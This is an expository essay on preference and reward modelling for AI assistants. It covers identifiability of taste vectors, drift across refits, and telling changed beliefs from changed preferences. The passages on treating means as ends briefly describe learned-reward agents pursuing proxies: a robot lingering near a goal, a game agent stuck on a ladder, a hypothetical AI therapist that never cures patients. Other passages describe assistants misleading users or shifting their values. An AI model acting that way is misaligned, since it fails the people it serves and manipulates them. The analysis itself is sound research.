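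A second theorem explains part of this. If nearly everyone prefers the hits to the obscure items, all the taste vectors must lie in the region where the hits rank higher. Any item whose vector is similar enough to those of the hits then also outranks the obscure items for every user, whether or not people like it more.

Models with similar accuracy could also differ greatly in how much of the catalogue they ever recommended. Ohsaka and Togashi simulated a system that recommended 50 items to each user, recorded which ones the user liked, and retrained on the results. On the film data, models with 128 or 256 dimensions did worse than one with 64 in the first round but better from then on, since they had collected data on a wider range of items. An ordinary test on stored data covers only the first round, so it can lead to choosing a vector with too few dimensions.

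These 2023 experiments used catalogues of thousands of items, but they help interpret the null result for chatbot answers. On records of films and songs, the same kind of model benefits from hundreds of dimensions. Some of those dimensions describe which items go together and may reveal little about individual people. Still, the experiments make it hard to argue that human tastes are generally too simple or too uniform for personal weights to help.

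The theorem applies less directly to an assistant, because it assumes a fixed list of items. When PReF shows a user only the best of several answers, K is 1 and the formula does not rule out any of them coming first. If the best answer for the receptionist falls halfway between two others, as the historical comedy did, it still cannot come first. But the assistant can write a new answer that scores higher for her on the things she cares about, provided the scoring functions measure those things.

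## Whether data can fix what each number means

When a factorized reward model learns the scoring functions and the weights together, the individual weights are not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the kind used to fit the model would leave more than one possible value for each weight. Suppose such a model predicts the receptionist's choices well and her first weight is negative. This does not show that she dislikes whatever the first scoring function measures. If the weight was positive last month, the difference does not show that she has changed.

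### Two descriptions of one user

Suppose an answer has the vector (3, 1), where the first number measures warmth and the second conciseness, and the receptionist's taste vector is (1, 2). The answer's score for her is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Now replace the second number of every answer with the sum of its two numbers, and subtract every user's second number from their first. The answer becomes (3, 4) and the receptionist becomes (−1, 2), so her first weight has changed from 1 to −1, but the score is still 3 × (−1) + 4 × 2 = 5. The scores for all other answers and users are also unchanged, so no amount of choice data could distinguish the two descriptions.

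Both descriptions are correct. In the new one, the second number is warmth and conciseness combined. Making an answer warmer while keeping that total fixed makes it less concise, and she cares more about conciseness than warmth. A weight gives the effect of changing one feature while the others stay the same, so even its sign can depend on what the other features are.

The general result uses an invertible matrix R, which is a way of recombining the numbers in a vector that can be undone. If φ holds an answer's scores on the shared functions and λ holds the user's weights, then

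λᵀφ = (λᵀR⁻¹)(Rφ)

Multiplying the item side by R and the user side by its inverse therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues state this for PReF, and trace to it the very large numbers that tended to appear in training. Eldagla and colleagues state it for Reward Basis Decomposition, and point out that the similarity between one scoring function and a concept such as helpfulness could take any value without changing any prediction.

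Extra assumptions can reduce this freedom. LoRe's requirement that weights be non-negative and sum to one rules out many alternatives. According to *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores* (2026), choosing the solution with the smallest numbers, counting both sides of the dot product equally, leaves only rotations and reflections. But a rotation can still turn (1, 2) into (2, −1), which makes the first weight the larger one and the second negative. These assumptions also come from the modeller, and users' choices do not test them.

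The data can fix the difference between any two answers' scores for a given user, because her choices depend on that difference. They can also fix the space that the scoring functions span, which is the set of all scoring rules the model can build by weighting them. If no combination of the functions rewards humour, none will after the modeller recombines them.

### Why similarity between vectors can be arbitrary

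Researchers often compare two users by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of their vectors divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that for some models this measure is arbitrary, even though the predicted scores are unique.

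Suppose a colleague has the taste vector (−1, 1). Her cosine similarity to the receptionist, whose vector is (1, 2), is 0.32. Multiplying every user's first number by 10 and dividing every answer's first number by 10 changes no prediction, but it changes the similarity to −0.96. Using 0.1 instead of 10 makes it 0.99. The two women's tastes can therefore look nearly opposite or nearly identical, depending on a choice of scale that the data can't determine.

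Whether this can happen depends on how training discourages large numbers. Steck and colleagues compared a penalty on the predicted scores with separate penalties on the user and item vectors. The penalty on scores permits any such rescaling. In an extreme case with as many dimensions as items, one permitted rescaling made the similarity between every pair of different items exactly zero. With separate penalties, the similarities are unique because only rotations are permitted, and these do not affect angles. However, earlier experiments had found that the penalty on scores gave more accurate predictions for new data, so the more accurate model may have arbitrary similarities. Steck and colleagues proved their results for linear models and expect similar or larger problems in deep networks.

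Rescaling affects the measure of influence that Dean and Morgenstern proposed, the dot product of a user's current and original taste vectors. Since both vectors have length one, this is their cosine similarity. After five comedies, the film viewer's similarity to her original taste was 0.73. Multiplying users' comedy numbers by 3 and dividing films' comedy numbers by 3 would raise it to 0.94. Dean and Morgenstern avoid the problem by assuming the item vectors are known and fixed, and they leave the case of learned vectors open. Their update rule also needs that assumption, because rescaling can change which direction is "towards the item".

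Even a quantity that is identifiable in principle can be hard to estimate from real data. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted their model to each. They combined each half's scoring functions and shared weights into a single direction in the space of 4,096 numbers that describe an answer. Recombining the functions cannot change this direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but their scores for answers had a correlation of 0.92. The directions must differ mostly in ways that real answers hardly vary, so the users' choices provide little evidence about which is right.

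### Drift that comes from refitting

A company that refits its model every month may get different axes each time. If the receptionist is at (1, 2) in the January fit and (−1, 2) in the February fit, she may seem to have come to dislike warm answers, even though every prediction about her is the same.

*Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization* (Zielnicki and Hsiao, 2025) measured this effect at Netflix by comparing three versions of a recommender, trained on data from different periods, before and after aligning their axes.

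| Average cosine similarity, in the test by Zielnicki and Hsiao | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Same user, two weeks apart | 0.013 | 0.82 |
| Same user, four weeks apart | 0.014 | 0.75 |
| Same item, two weeks apart | 0.042 | 0.82 |
| Same item, four weeks apart | 0.095 | 0.82 |

Without alignment, a user's vector was almost unrelated to her own vector from two weeks earlier, which could be mistaken for a change in taste by nearly every customer. After alignment, the similarity for items was the same at both intervals, while the similarity for users fell from 0.82 to 0.75. That drop may reflect real changes in what people wanted to watch, but the test cannot separate these from errors in estimating users' vectors.

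The alignment first puts each fit into a standard form using singular value decomposition, which PReF also uses to start its training. It then finds the rotation that brings the new item vectors as close as possible to the old ones and applies it to both the item and user vectors, which leaves predictions unchanged. Zielnicki and Hsiao match the items because they expect items to be more stable than users.

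This assumption is riskier for an assistant than for a film, which stays the same from month to month, because an assistant keeps writing new answers and its developer may replace the underlying model. To match successive fits, each new version of the reward model would have to score the same stored set of old answers.

### Other ways to keep the axes fixed

A developer could keep the vectors of a few anchor answers fixed and ask users to judge those answers again from time to time. A model with six dimensions needs at least six anchors, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, because with fewer, some recombinations would go unnoticed. In the two-dimensional example, an answer at (0, 1) stays at (0, 1) when the receptionist's first weight changes sign, so that anchor alone would not prevent the change, but adding the answer at (3, 1) would.

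Anchors work only if they keep the same meaning for people. A joke may stop being funny, and someone who has seen an answer before may judge it differently. If the receptionist now prefers an answer about rest breaks because she has learned the law, the model may record a change in her taste instead of a change in her beliefs.

Survey questions can also tie an axis to something outside the model. The developer could ask users how much they like short answers and find the combination of weights that best predicts their replies. That prediction stays the same however the model's axes change. But this method assumes that people understand the question and use the rating scale the same way each time. After a year with a talkative assistant, the receptionist might think an answer is short when she would once have thought it was long.

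Wojtowicz and colleagues instead used a language model to name the dimensions and compare options on them, so the axes depend on which model is used. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write contrasting answers for six concepts, using identical prompts, and computed a direction for each concept from each model's text. The two models' directions had a similarity of 0.95 for creativity but −0.25 for repetition, which means the repetition directions were slightly more than a right angle apart, although both sets of text illustrated the concept correctly. Switching language models could therefore change the sign of a user's apparent preference about repetition.

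*Modeling Bipartite Dynamic Networks* (2026) fits all the time periods together, penalising large movements between them, and then applies the same rotation to every period, so the rotation can't create or hide movement from one period to the next. However, the penalty favours gradual change, so a sudden change after one conversation might look smaller or slower than it was. The coordinates still have meaning only relative to the orientation the modeller chose.

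To judge whether a user has changed, it is often safest to compare the models' predictions rather than their coordinates. A developer could store 200 pairs of answers and compare the choices that the January and June models predict the receptionist would make. A change of axes cannot affect this comparison. However, both models must predict well on those pairs, and the comparison can miss changes that the pairs do not cover.

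### A changed user, assistant or subject

Fixed axes do not show what caused a change in someone's reactions. Suppose the receptionist liked eight of ten long answers in March but only four of ten in June. Her reactions alone are not enough to determine whether she became less patient, the assistant's long answers got worse after an update, or she moved from questions about careers to urgent questions about shifts.

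More data of the same kind would not show what each number means. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026) points out that two models that predict the same pattern of interactions remain indistinguishable even with infinite data. If the model can take any smooth form, the data do not determine which of its numbers describe the user's circumstances and which stay the same when those circumstances change. To separate the two, the modeller has to restrict the model in advance, and how well this works depends on how good those restrictions are.

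If a change in society doubled every user's weight on warmth, the model could fit the data equally well by treating every answer as twice as warm. With anchors, the model attributes the change to users, but only because the developer has assumed that the anchors stayed the same. This ambiguity matters for an assistant with millions of users, because the assistant could influence many of them in the same direction.

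An observer can easily mistake a change in a system for a change in its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on a short-video platform that ran a week-long campaign of videos in which celebrities urged people to go to bed. For a random group of users, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. The group's late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Someone with only the viewing records might conclude that the campaign had given people a lasting taste for late-night videos.

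The platform had also recorded which videos it recommended, so Luo and colleagues could split the number of videos played into the number recommended and the share of recommendations that users played. Recommendations shifted for weeks towards subjects that fans of celebrity videos also tended to see, such as games and sports. The share played rose in almost every category, and the rise had no clear relation to celebrity content. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had mainly learned about users' existing tastes, because the campaign showed people videos that the recommender would not normally have shown them.

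Random assignment shows that the campaign caused the increase, but the split leaves some doubt about how. Users may have played more of what they saw because the recommender chose better videos within each category, or because they had changed. Luo and colleagues favour the first explanation but cannot rule out a general change in users' attachment to the platform.

To make a similar distinction, an assistant's developer would need to record the assistant's version, the questions and every answer. The developer could also show the receptionist her March questions with both the old and the new assistant's answers. If she still liked the old long answers, a change in the assistant or in what she asks about would be the better explanation.

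### What the assistant never tries

Some tastes, such as the receptionist's wish for answers that mention her faith, stay unknown because nothing the assistant offers reveals them. In Luo and colleagues' framework, a recommender that underestimates a user's interest in a subject rarely recommends that subject, so it gets little evidence of its mistake.

More answers do not necessarily solve this. If the warm answers are also always the long ones, thousands of choices cannot show whether the receptionist likes warmth or length. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) makes a similar argument about consumers learning their own tastes. What they learn depends on how the features of their past experiences varied together, and more experience does not necessarily teach them more. So the receptionist herself may not know which she prefers.

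### Recovering a taste that moves

A changing taste is harder to observe, because each recommendation that reveals the taste also changes it. Dean and Morgenstern proved that, in their model, the user's affinities still determine her starting vector locally if the recommended items span the space. No other starting vector close to hers would then produce the same affinities. For a vector of six numbers, the recommendations must include six items, none of which is a weighted sum of the others.

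The film viewer example shows why it matters to show varied films. She starts at (0.6, 0.8), and the recommender is given her step size of 0.5 but not her tastes. It shows the comedy (1, 0) and records an affinity of 0.6. Since her vector has length one, her taste for history must be either 0.8 or −0.8. The comedy moves her to (0.75, 0.66) in the first case and (0.75, −0.66) in the second. Showing it again gives an affinity of 0.75 either way. The two cases would remain indistinguishable after a hundred more comedies, but one history film would distinguish them, because her affinity for it would be either 0.66 or −0.66.

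Recovery works because, before the rescaling to length one, each item moves the vector only along the item's own direction. The comedy changes only her first number at that stage, so her later reaction to a history film still carries information about where she started. If the recommender did not know the step size, it could repeat the comedy and work out the step size from the rise in her affinity for it from 0.6 to 0.75.

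The proof assumes that the recommender knows every item vector, the update rule and the step sizes, and that it observes affinities without error. Dean and Morgenstern leave estimation from noisy reactions to future work. Developers of assistants usually see only which answer a user preferred, and they also have to learn the item vectors and the update rule.

*Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations* (Sattar, Jedra and Dean, 2024) studies a case in which the rule is unknown. In its model, each item shifts the user's state by an amount that depends only on the item, and the effect of past items fades. The user's reaction to a new item depends on both the item and her current state. The paper shows that one long record of known items and noisy reactions is enough to learn how seeing one item changes the reaction to a later one. As in the static case, the state can be determined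 only up to a change of axes.

The method needs a lot of data from each person. If each item has six numbers and the model uses the ten previous items, it must estimate an effect for each pairing of a current number with a past one. That makes 6 × 6 × 10 = 360 unknowns, so it needs at least 360 reactions from one person, and more if they are noisy. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of reactions, so halving it takes about four times as many. A developer could reduce the data needed from each person by assuming that everyone changes according to the same rule, but that assumption is false if some people change more easily than others.

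The items also have to vary enough. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (Sattar, Jedra and colleagues, 2026) explains that in systems of this kind, the sequence of inputs can determine whether anyone can recover the state at all. Its guarantees rely on random inputs that vary equally in every direction. An assistant that always gives the receptionist the answer it predicts she will like best provides much less variety. To learn more about her, it would sometimes have to give her answers it expects her to like less.

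## Telling a changed belief from a changed preference

Suppose a developer has fixed the model's axes and collected enough varied choices to measure accurately how much the receptionist likes each option. She likes the idea of an evening course in data analysis half as much in June as she did in March. The developer still can't tell whether she has lost interest in becoming an analyst or now doubts that the course would make her one.

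### Two explanations for one number

Decision theorists usually treat a person's liking for an option as an expected value. If the option either leads to one result or changes nothing, then

liking = how much she wants the result × how likely she thinks it is

Suppose that in March the receptionist wants an analyst's job with a strength of 10 and thinks the evening course has a 0.6 chance of getting her one, so her liking for the course is 6. By June her liking has fallen to 3. Her belief may have halved to 0.3 because the assistant told her that employers ignore evening courses. Or her desire for the job may have halved to 5 because a long conversation about her father left her caring less about a career. A taste vector stores only her liking for the course, so it records the same change either way.

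Asking about a second course doesn't show whether her belief or her want changed if the developer doesn't know her belief about that course either. In March she gave a full-time course a 0.9 chance of leading to the same job, so her liking for it was 9, and in June it is 4.5. Her June likings of 3 for the evening course and 4.5 for the full-time one fit a want that fell from 10 to 5 with her beliefs still at 0.6 and 0.9, but they also fit a want still at 10 with beliefs that fell to 0.3 and 0.45. Since no probability can exceed 1, her want must be at least 4.5, but the developer can't learn anything more about it from these likings. Each further course adds another unknown belief. If only her liking for the evening course had fallen, a changed belief would be the better explanation, because losing interest in the job should lower both likings. But a fall in both doesn't show that she lost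 interest, because one gloomy remark about the job market could lower her beliefs about every course at once.

The difference between these two descriptions affects what the receptionist will do next, whereas a change of axes does not. If her belief changed, her liking for the evening course should return to 6 when the assistant withdraws its claim about employers and she accepts the correction. If her preference changed instead, her liking should stay at 3.

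### Inferring beliefs from bets

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to separate beliefs from preferences using choices between bets. *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) describes theories of this type as ones in which a person's preferences between acts determine both her probabilities and her utilities, numbers for how much she values each outcome. Suppose someone offers the receptionist a choice between £100 if the rota is illegal and £100 if it is legal. If she takes the first bet, she presumably thinks the rota is more likely to be illegal than legal.

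That inference assumes £100 is worth the same to her in both cases. If the rota is illegal, she may need the money for a lawyer, and it might then be worth twice as much. Even if she thinks there is only a 40% chance that the rota is illegal, the first bet is then worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to her and the second 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. A colleague who values the money equally in both cases and thinks there is a 57% chance that the rota is illegal would prefer the first bet by the same ratio. Economists call this state-dependent utility. Health insurance is a standard example, because money may be worth more or less to people when they are ill.

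Savage's rules exclude some kinds of state-dependence, such as when one prize is better than another in one state but worse in the other. They allow the kind in the example, where everything matters more in one state. Karni and Schmeidler developed a theory that determines both probability and utility without assuming that a person's preferences in one state resemble her preferences in another. Another solution is to ask her about imaginary bets in which a device with known odds decides both the prize and the state, so that her answers don't depend on how likely she thinks each state is. An assistant's developer rarely has answers to such questions. The receptionist's desire for a new job may also depend on the state, since she has more reason to leave if the hospital is breaking the law.

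Economists who study education have a similar difficulty. They can see who enrols in college, but they can't tell how much later earnings matter to students without knowing what those students expect to earn. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, points out that the same choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations.

Watching a person make a series of choices still doesn't settle whether her beliefs or her preferences changed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods from economics and machine learning that infer what people want from their choices. Someone who has two possible actions in each of ten situations reveals only ten choice probabilities, but her rewards, patience and beliefs about where each action leads involve about 200 unknown numbers. A modeller can always fit her behaviour perfectly by setting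 the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that she chooses it. But this reward already includes what she expects to follow from the action, so predictions based on it can be wrong once the consequences change.

Rawat and Rust describe several extra assumptions that can help. The most common is that people's beliefs are correct, but a developer can't assume this when checking whether an assistant has misled someone. In some cases the modeller can instead assume that the reward is known. For example, a professional tennis player serves to win the game, so where the player serves can reveal beliefs about which serves work. Observing someone in two environments with sufficiently different rules can also identify her rewards, up to a constant. For the receptionist, that would mean seeing her choose again when the courses offer different chances of a job, and knowing that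 she understands those chances.

### Changes at the root

Philosophers distinguish between a preference that changes because a belief changed and a change in a fundamental preference itself. In the abstract of *A model of non-informational preference change* (2011, on PhilArchive), Franz Dietrich and Christian List write that standard rational choice theory allows only the first. It treats people's fundamental preferences as fixed and attributes any change in their other preferences to new information. Dietrich and List object that experiences and psychological changes can also alter preferences without teaching the person anything.

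*Preference Change*, by Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, adds the case of a possibility that someone had not foreseen. The receptionist's change of career may have been one. If so, she had no belief about her chances and no settled desire for the job before the assistant suggested it, and the product above has no starting values for her.

It can also be hard to say which preferences are basic. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that sees a user choose vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them but thinks they are healthier, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Similarly, the receptionist may want an analyst's job because she believes the salary would pay for her father's care. If she learns that analysts earn less than she thought,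 her desire for the job may fall from 10 to 5 although she cares about her father as much as before. A modeller who separates her desire for the job from her belief about the course would record a changed preference, although the cause was a change in her belief about the salary.

### Goals behind mistaken choices

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows that a learner can sometimes recover a person's goals from her choices even when her beliefs are false. The person compares two short clips of a robot's behaviour and picks the better one. From these choices, the learner tries to infer the reward function that expresses her goals.

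Their first example is a grid in which the person wants the robot to reach a treasure quickly. Suppose the grid is a row of six cells. The robot starts in the second cell from the left, and the treasure is in the last cell on the right. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and reaching the treasure adds 10. In clip A the robot takes one step left, and in clip B it takes two steps right. Someone who thinks the row has solid walls should prefer B. Someone who thinks the row wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, should prefer A, because it leaves the robot one step from the treasure.

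Marklund and Van Roy compare three ways of scoring a clip. The partial return adds up the rewards within the clip. The cumulative advantage adds up how far each move falls short of the best move available, so a perfect clip scores 0. The bootstrapped return adds the reward the person expects after the clip ends:

score = r(step 1) + r(step 2) + … + r(last step) + V(final situation)

Here r is the reward for each step, and V is her estimate of all the reward still to come. The table gives the scores in the six-cell example.

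| Score | Clips A and B, for someone who expects walls | Clips A and B, for someone who expects wrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 and −2 | −1 and −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 and 0 | 0 and −2 |
| Bootstrapped return | 4 and 6 | 8 and 6 |

The partial return favours A whatever the person believes, because A is shorter. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed the cumulative advantage and found that it predicted people's choices in a grid task better than the partial return did. The cumulative advantage and the bootstrapped return predict the same preferred clip for each person, but a learner that uses the cumulative advantage can draw the wrong conclusion about why the person prefers it.

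Suppose the row has walls but the person thinks it wraps around. If the learner uses the cumulative advantage, it assumes she knows about the walls. Her choice of A then fits only if she wants the robot to go left, and the learner may send the robot into the wall. If it uses the bootstrapped return instead, it estimates r and V separately and doesn't require V to be accurate, so it can give the left-hand cell a high V and still infer that she wants only the treasure.

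The learner can separate r from V by using clips that end in the same place. Suppose the robot moves two steps right in one clip, and in another it goes left first and reaches the same cell in four steps. Both clips have the same V, whatever the person believes about the walls, so her choice between them depends only on r over the steps taken.

### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy's main result, the Alignment Theorem, rests on two axioms:

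1. Some reward function represents the person's preferences about the whole future, including uncertain futures.
2. She judges clips as if she imagined each one continuing in some fixed way. She prefers one clip to another exactly when she would prefer the future that begins with it and then unfolds as she imagines.

The second axiom allows the imagined future to be unrealistic, but requires that the robot's starting point not affect how often it visits each situation in the long run. The theorem is that some pair of functions r and V reproduces all her preferences between clips, and that in any such pair, r correctly represents her preferences about the whole future. A learner that finds one such pair has therefore found her goals, even if V is full of mistakes.

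The test used two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed the grid had solid walls and the other believed it wrapped around, so they often made different choices. The learner recovered the same goal from both. With three-step clips that ended in different cells, it needed about 15,000 choices to bring the typical error in the estimated rewards down to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when the clips ended in the same cell. The method also works if a person ignores the future, because V can be zero everywhere.

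This improves on assuming that people know the facts. In principle, it could let an assistant learn that the receptionist wants a secure income even if she is wrong about which courses lead to one. But all the choices came from simulated people who followed the model exactly, and 15,000 is a lot for a grid of 25 cells.

### Whether the result carries over to conversations

Developers usually ask which of two answers to the same message a user prefers. In the theorem's terms, the answers are one-step clips that start in the same situation and end in different ones. The standard training method assumes that people choose by the partial return. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people instead choose by the bootstrapped return, and rewards depend only on the situation, the method learns V from these comparisons and treats it as the reward.

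Switching to the bootstrapped return does not by itself distinguish a changed belief from a changed preference. When two answers are compared, the reward for their shared starting situation cancels out, so the choice depends only on V. If rewards also depend on the answer, the choice reveals only the sum of that reward and V. The receptionist may prefer an encouraging answer because she enjoys encouragement or because she thinks following it will get her a job, and her choice between two answers does not show which.

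Comparing longer conversations helps only if different conversations can end in the same situation. If the situation is the whole transcript, they never do, and the model can fit any choice by assigning their endings different values of V. The theorem avoids this by assuming a finite set of situations that clips can visit in any order. A developer could come closer to that assumption by describing each ending briefly, for instance by whether the user has enrolled and how much money she has left. The method would then need a good short description of the user and her circumstances before it began. Marklund and Van Roy also call it a strong assumption that the person's reward depends on a state she can observe, and a transcript doesn't show whether the user will enjoy the job.

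The theorem also assumes that the user's goals and way of imagining the future are fixed, but a conversation may change both. If the developer had enough choices from before and after the conversation, it could fit r and V separately for each period. If only V had changed, the user's beliefs must have changed. If r had changed too, V would probably have changed with it, because her estimate of future reward depends on what she finds rewarding. The developer would then have to work out whether her old beliefs, combined with her new goals, could produce the new V. Her beliefs and goals would also have to stay constant while she made thousands of choices in each period.

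*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an easier case, in which a person's goals stay fixed while she learns how to achieve them. For example, a film viewer might sample many genres before settling on thrillers. The researchers first assume only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then learn which choice is best for her, but the researchers prove that no method can always recover how much she likes the alternatives. A viewer who watches only thrillers gives little evidence of whether she dislikes musicals slightly or strongly.

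They get a better result by assuming that she picks options with probabilities that follow her estimated rewards, much as in the Bradley-Terry rule, and that her estimates approach the true rewards quickly enough. An observer can then recover the rewards from how often she picks each option, once the modeller fixes the sum of the rewards. A conversation with an assistant may satisfy neither condition. The assistant could mislead her and move her estimates away from the truth, and what she finds rewarding could also change.

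### Mistaking a means for an end

Treating V as reward can lead to bad behaviour even if nobody's beliefs change. Marklund and colleagues show this with three situations: a common one with no reward, an unpleasant one with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward. Suppose the goal is worth 20, and the robot returns to the common situation after each success and waits 100 steps on average before it can try again. The best plan earns about 0.19 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward function gives the unpleasant situation a score of 1, because it is close to the goal and people value that. The robot then scores higher by staying there forever than by reaching the goal, although its true reward for staying is −1 per step.

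They also describe an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a learned reward function. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed at the top. Their example closest to an assistant is a hypothetical AI therapist that treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion, first briefly and then for longer. If the learned reward counts each short success as an end in itself, and cured patients stop coming, the therapist may keep asking for short successes and never cure anyone.

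### An experiment on what people believe about a learner

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a system is trained on people's comparisons of clips or answers. These people also have beliefs about the system, and Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether those beliefs affect their choices in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. A driving instructor, for example, might approve of overtaking for a skilled student but not for a clumsy one, while wanting both to arrive quickly and safely.

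Dandekar and colleagues randomly assigned 259 people to three groups. One group watched a video of a simulated self-driving car that obeyed the traffic laws and overtook a slower car safely. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips of a pair, but it saved time in one and drove more cautiously in the other. In one pair, for example, it overtook a slow car in one clip and stayed behind it in the other.

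After attention and quality checks, 146 people remained, and the researchers analysed 46 from each group. They averaged each person's answers, counting only those given with extreme confidence. A test for any difference between the three groups gave p = 0.033. People who had seen the crashes made more cautious choices than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which Dandekar and colleagues class as small. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crashes would be more cautious 31 percentage points more often than less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

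The result suggests that people's choices depend partly on what they think a system can do. A developer could therefore mistake a belief about the car's skill for a strong preference for caution. But watching a crash may also have made participants briefly care more about safety, whatever they thought of this car. When participants wrote about which skills the car should learn, GPT-4 gave lower safety ratings to the answers of those who had seen the crashes. This supports the belief explanation but doesn't rule out the other. A stronger test would also ask participants to make choices about a different car they knew to be reliable. If the crash video made them more cautious about that car too, it probably changed how much they cared about safety.

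Dandekar and colleagues also simulated the effects of a person's wrong belief about a robot that had to avoid cliffs and sometimes moved at random. In three of the four cases they tried, the robot performed best when the simulated person knew how often it moved at random. If the robot did so often but the person thought it rarely did, it learned to walk too close to the edge.

### Correcting a belief and judging a change of values

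The distinction affects what an assistant should do about a change it has caused. If the receptionist has lost interest in the evening course because the assistant gave her a false figure, the assistant can give her the right one. If she has come to care less about a career, there may be no figure to correct. People who know exactly what happened may still disagree about whether the assistant should have influenced her values in that way.

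A rule that only rewards a system for keeping a user's likes unchanged, such as Dean and Morgenstern's, treats a changed belief and a changed preference alike. A modeller who separates the two can consider why Bob now likes the conspiracy theories. If he likes them because he thinks they are true, and he has always wanted to know the truth, then that unchanged goal is a reason not to show him more of them.

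Dandekar and colleagues' standard for influencing beliefs is that a developer should show people a representative sample of a system's behaviour, because what they see can change their choices. Hiding the system's failures so that people choose what the developer wants would be manipulation. The same standard could apply to an assistant that describes careers to the receptionist. If it tells her only about people who retrained successfully, she may form a false belief about how retraining usually turns out, even if every story is true.

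The standard is harder to apply to a change of values. A representative sample of analysts' lives might give her an accurate idea of the work, but it wouldn't settle how much she should value ambition compared with time with her father. A judge might ask whether she knew the assistant was trying to influence her, could have resisted, and endorses the change when she thinks about it later. Her endorsement isn't conclusive, because the conversation may also have changed the standards she judges by.

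Correcting a belief may also fail to undo its effects. Suppose she enrols because she believes an exaggerated success rate, and then discovers that she loves working with data. When she learns the true rate, she may want to continue anyway. The false belief led to a new basic preference that no longer depends on that belief.

### Data that would separate the two

Choices between answers are rarely enough to tell a changed belief from a changed preference, but a developer could collect other evidence. The table shows the result to expect from each kind in June if the receptionist's liking for the evening course has fallen from 6 to 3 because her beliefs changed, or because her preferences did.

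| Evidence | If her belief halved | If her want halved |
|---|---|---|
| Her stated chance that the course leads to a job | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Her liking for a guaranteed job as an analyst | 10 | 5 |
| The known chance of such a job that she likes as much as the course | 30% | 60% |
| Her liking for the course after she accepts evidence that the chance is 0.6 | 6 | 3 |

The simplest method is for a developer to ask the receptionist for a probability before and after a conversation. Manski has long argued that economists should measure expectations instead of assuming them, and he later urged them to study how people revise their expectations after unexpected shocks. The receptionist's answer would not be exact. If she says 0.3 but means anything from 0.25 to 0.35, a liking of 3 implies a want between about 8.6 and 12, which still rules out a fall in the want to 5.

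The developer could measure her belief without asking her for a number by offering her choices with known odds. For example, the developer could describe a lottery that gives her an analyst's job with a stated probability, and change the probability until she likes the lottery and the course equally. If she trusts the stated odds and values the job the same whether she wins it or earns it, her desire for the job cancels out, and the probability at that point equals her belief that the course will get her the job. Someone who takes pride in qualifying might value the earned job more, and the method would then overestimate her belief in the course.

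The developer can test this explanation by having the assistant correct her. If the assistant shows her good evidence that the chance is 0.6 and her liking for the course returns to 6, a changed belief explains the fall. If her liking stays at 3, she may want the job less, or she may not believe the correction. The developer can distinguish these by asking for her probability again. If she now says 0.6 but likes the course no better, she probably wants the job less. If she still says 0.3, the correction hasn't tested how much she wants the job, and she may need to hear the evidence from someone other than the assistant that misled her.

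## Whether changing one belief moves the others

Suppose the assistant corrects what the receptionist believes about evening courses, and she accepts the correction. She may also become more hopeful about full-time courses and about leaving the hospital, or she may change her mind only about evening courses. A modeller who describes her with a short vector assumes that some of her opinions change together, because if a few numbers produce all her opinions, changing one number changes every opinion that depends on it.

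Political scientists have studied the same question in voters. In a 1964 essay, Philip Converse distinguished static constraint, which is how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others, from dynamic constraint, which is how much changing one opinion changes related ones. Researchers call a change in an untargeted opinion spillover, and often report it as a share of the change in the targeted opinion.

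### What a short vector predicts

Suppose a vector of two numbers determines the receptionist's opinions about her work. Each opinion also has a vector, and her agreement with it is the dot product of the two, as her affinity for a film was. Opinion A, that the hospital treats its staff fairly, has the vector (1, 0). Opinion B, that the hospital is well run, has (0.6, 0.8). Opinion C, that the health service deserves more money, has (0, 1).

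The assistant criticises the rota and lowers her first number by 0.2. Her agreement with A falls by 0.2 and her agreement with B falls by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, a spillover of 60%, although the assistant said nothing about how well the hospital is run. To lower A by 0.2 without changing B, the assistant would also have to raise her second number by 0.15, because 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0, but that would raise her agreement with C by 0.15. With only two numbers, no shift can change A without also changing B or C.

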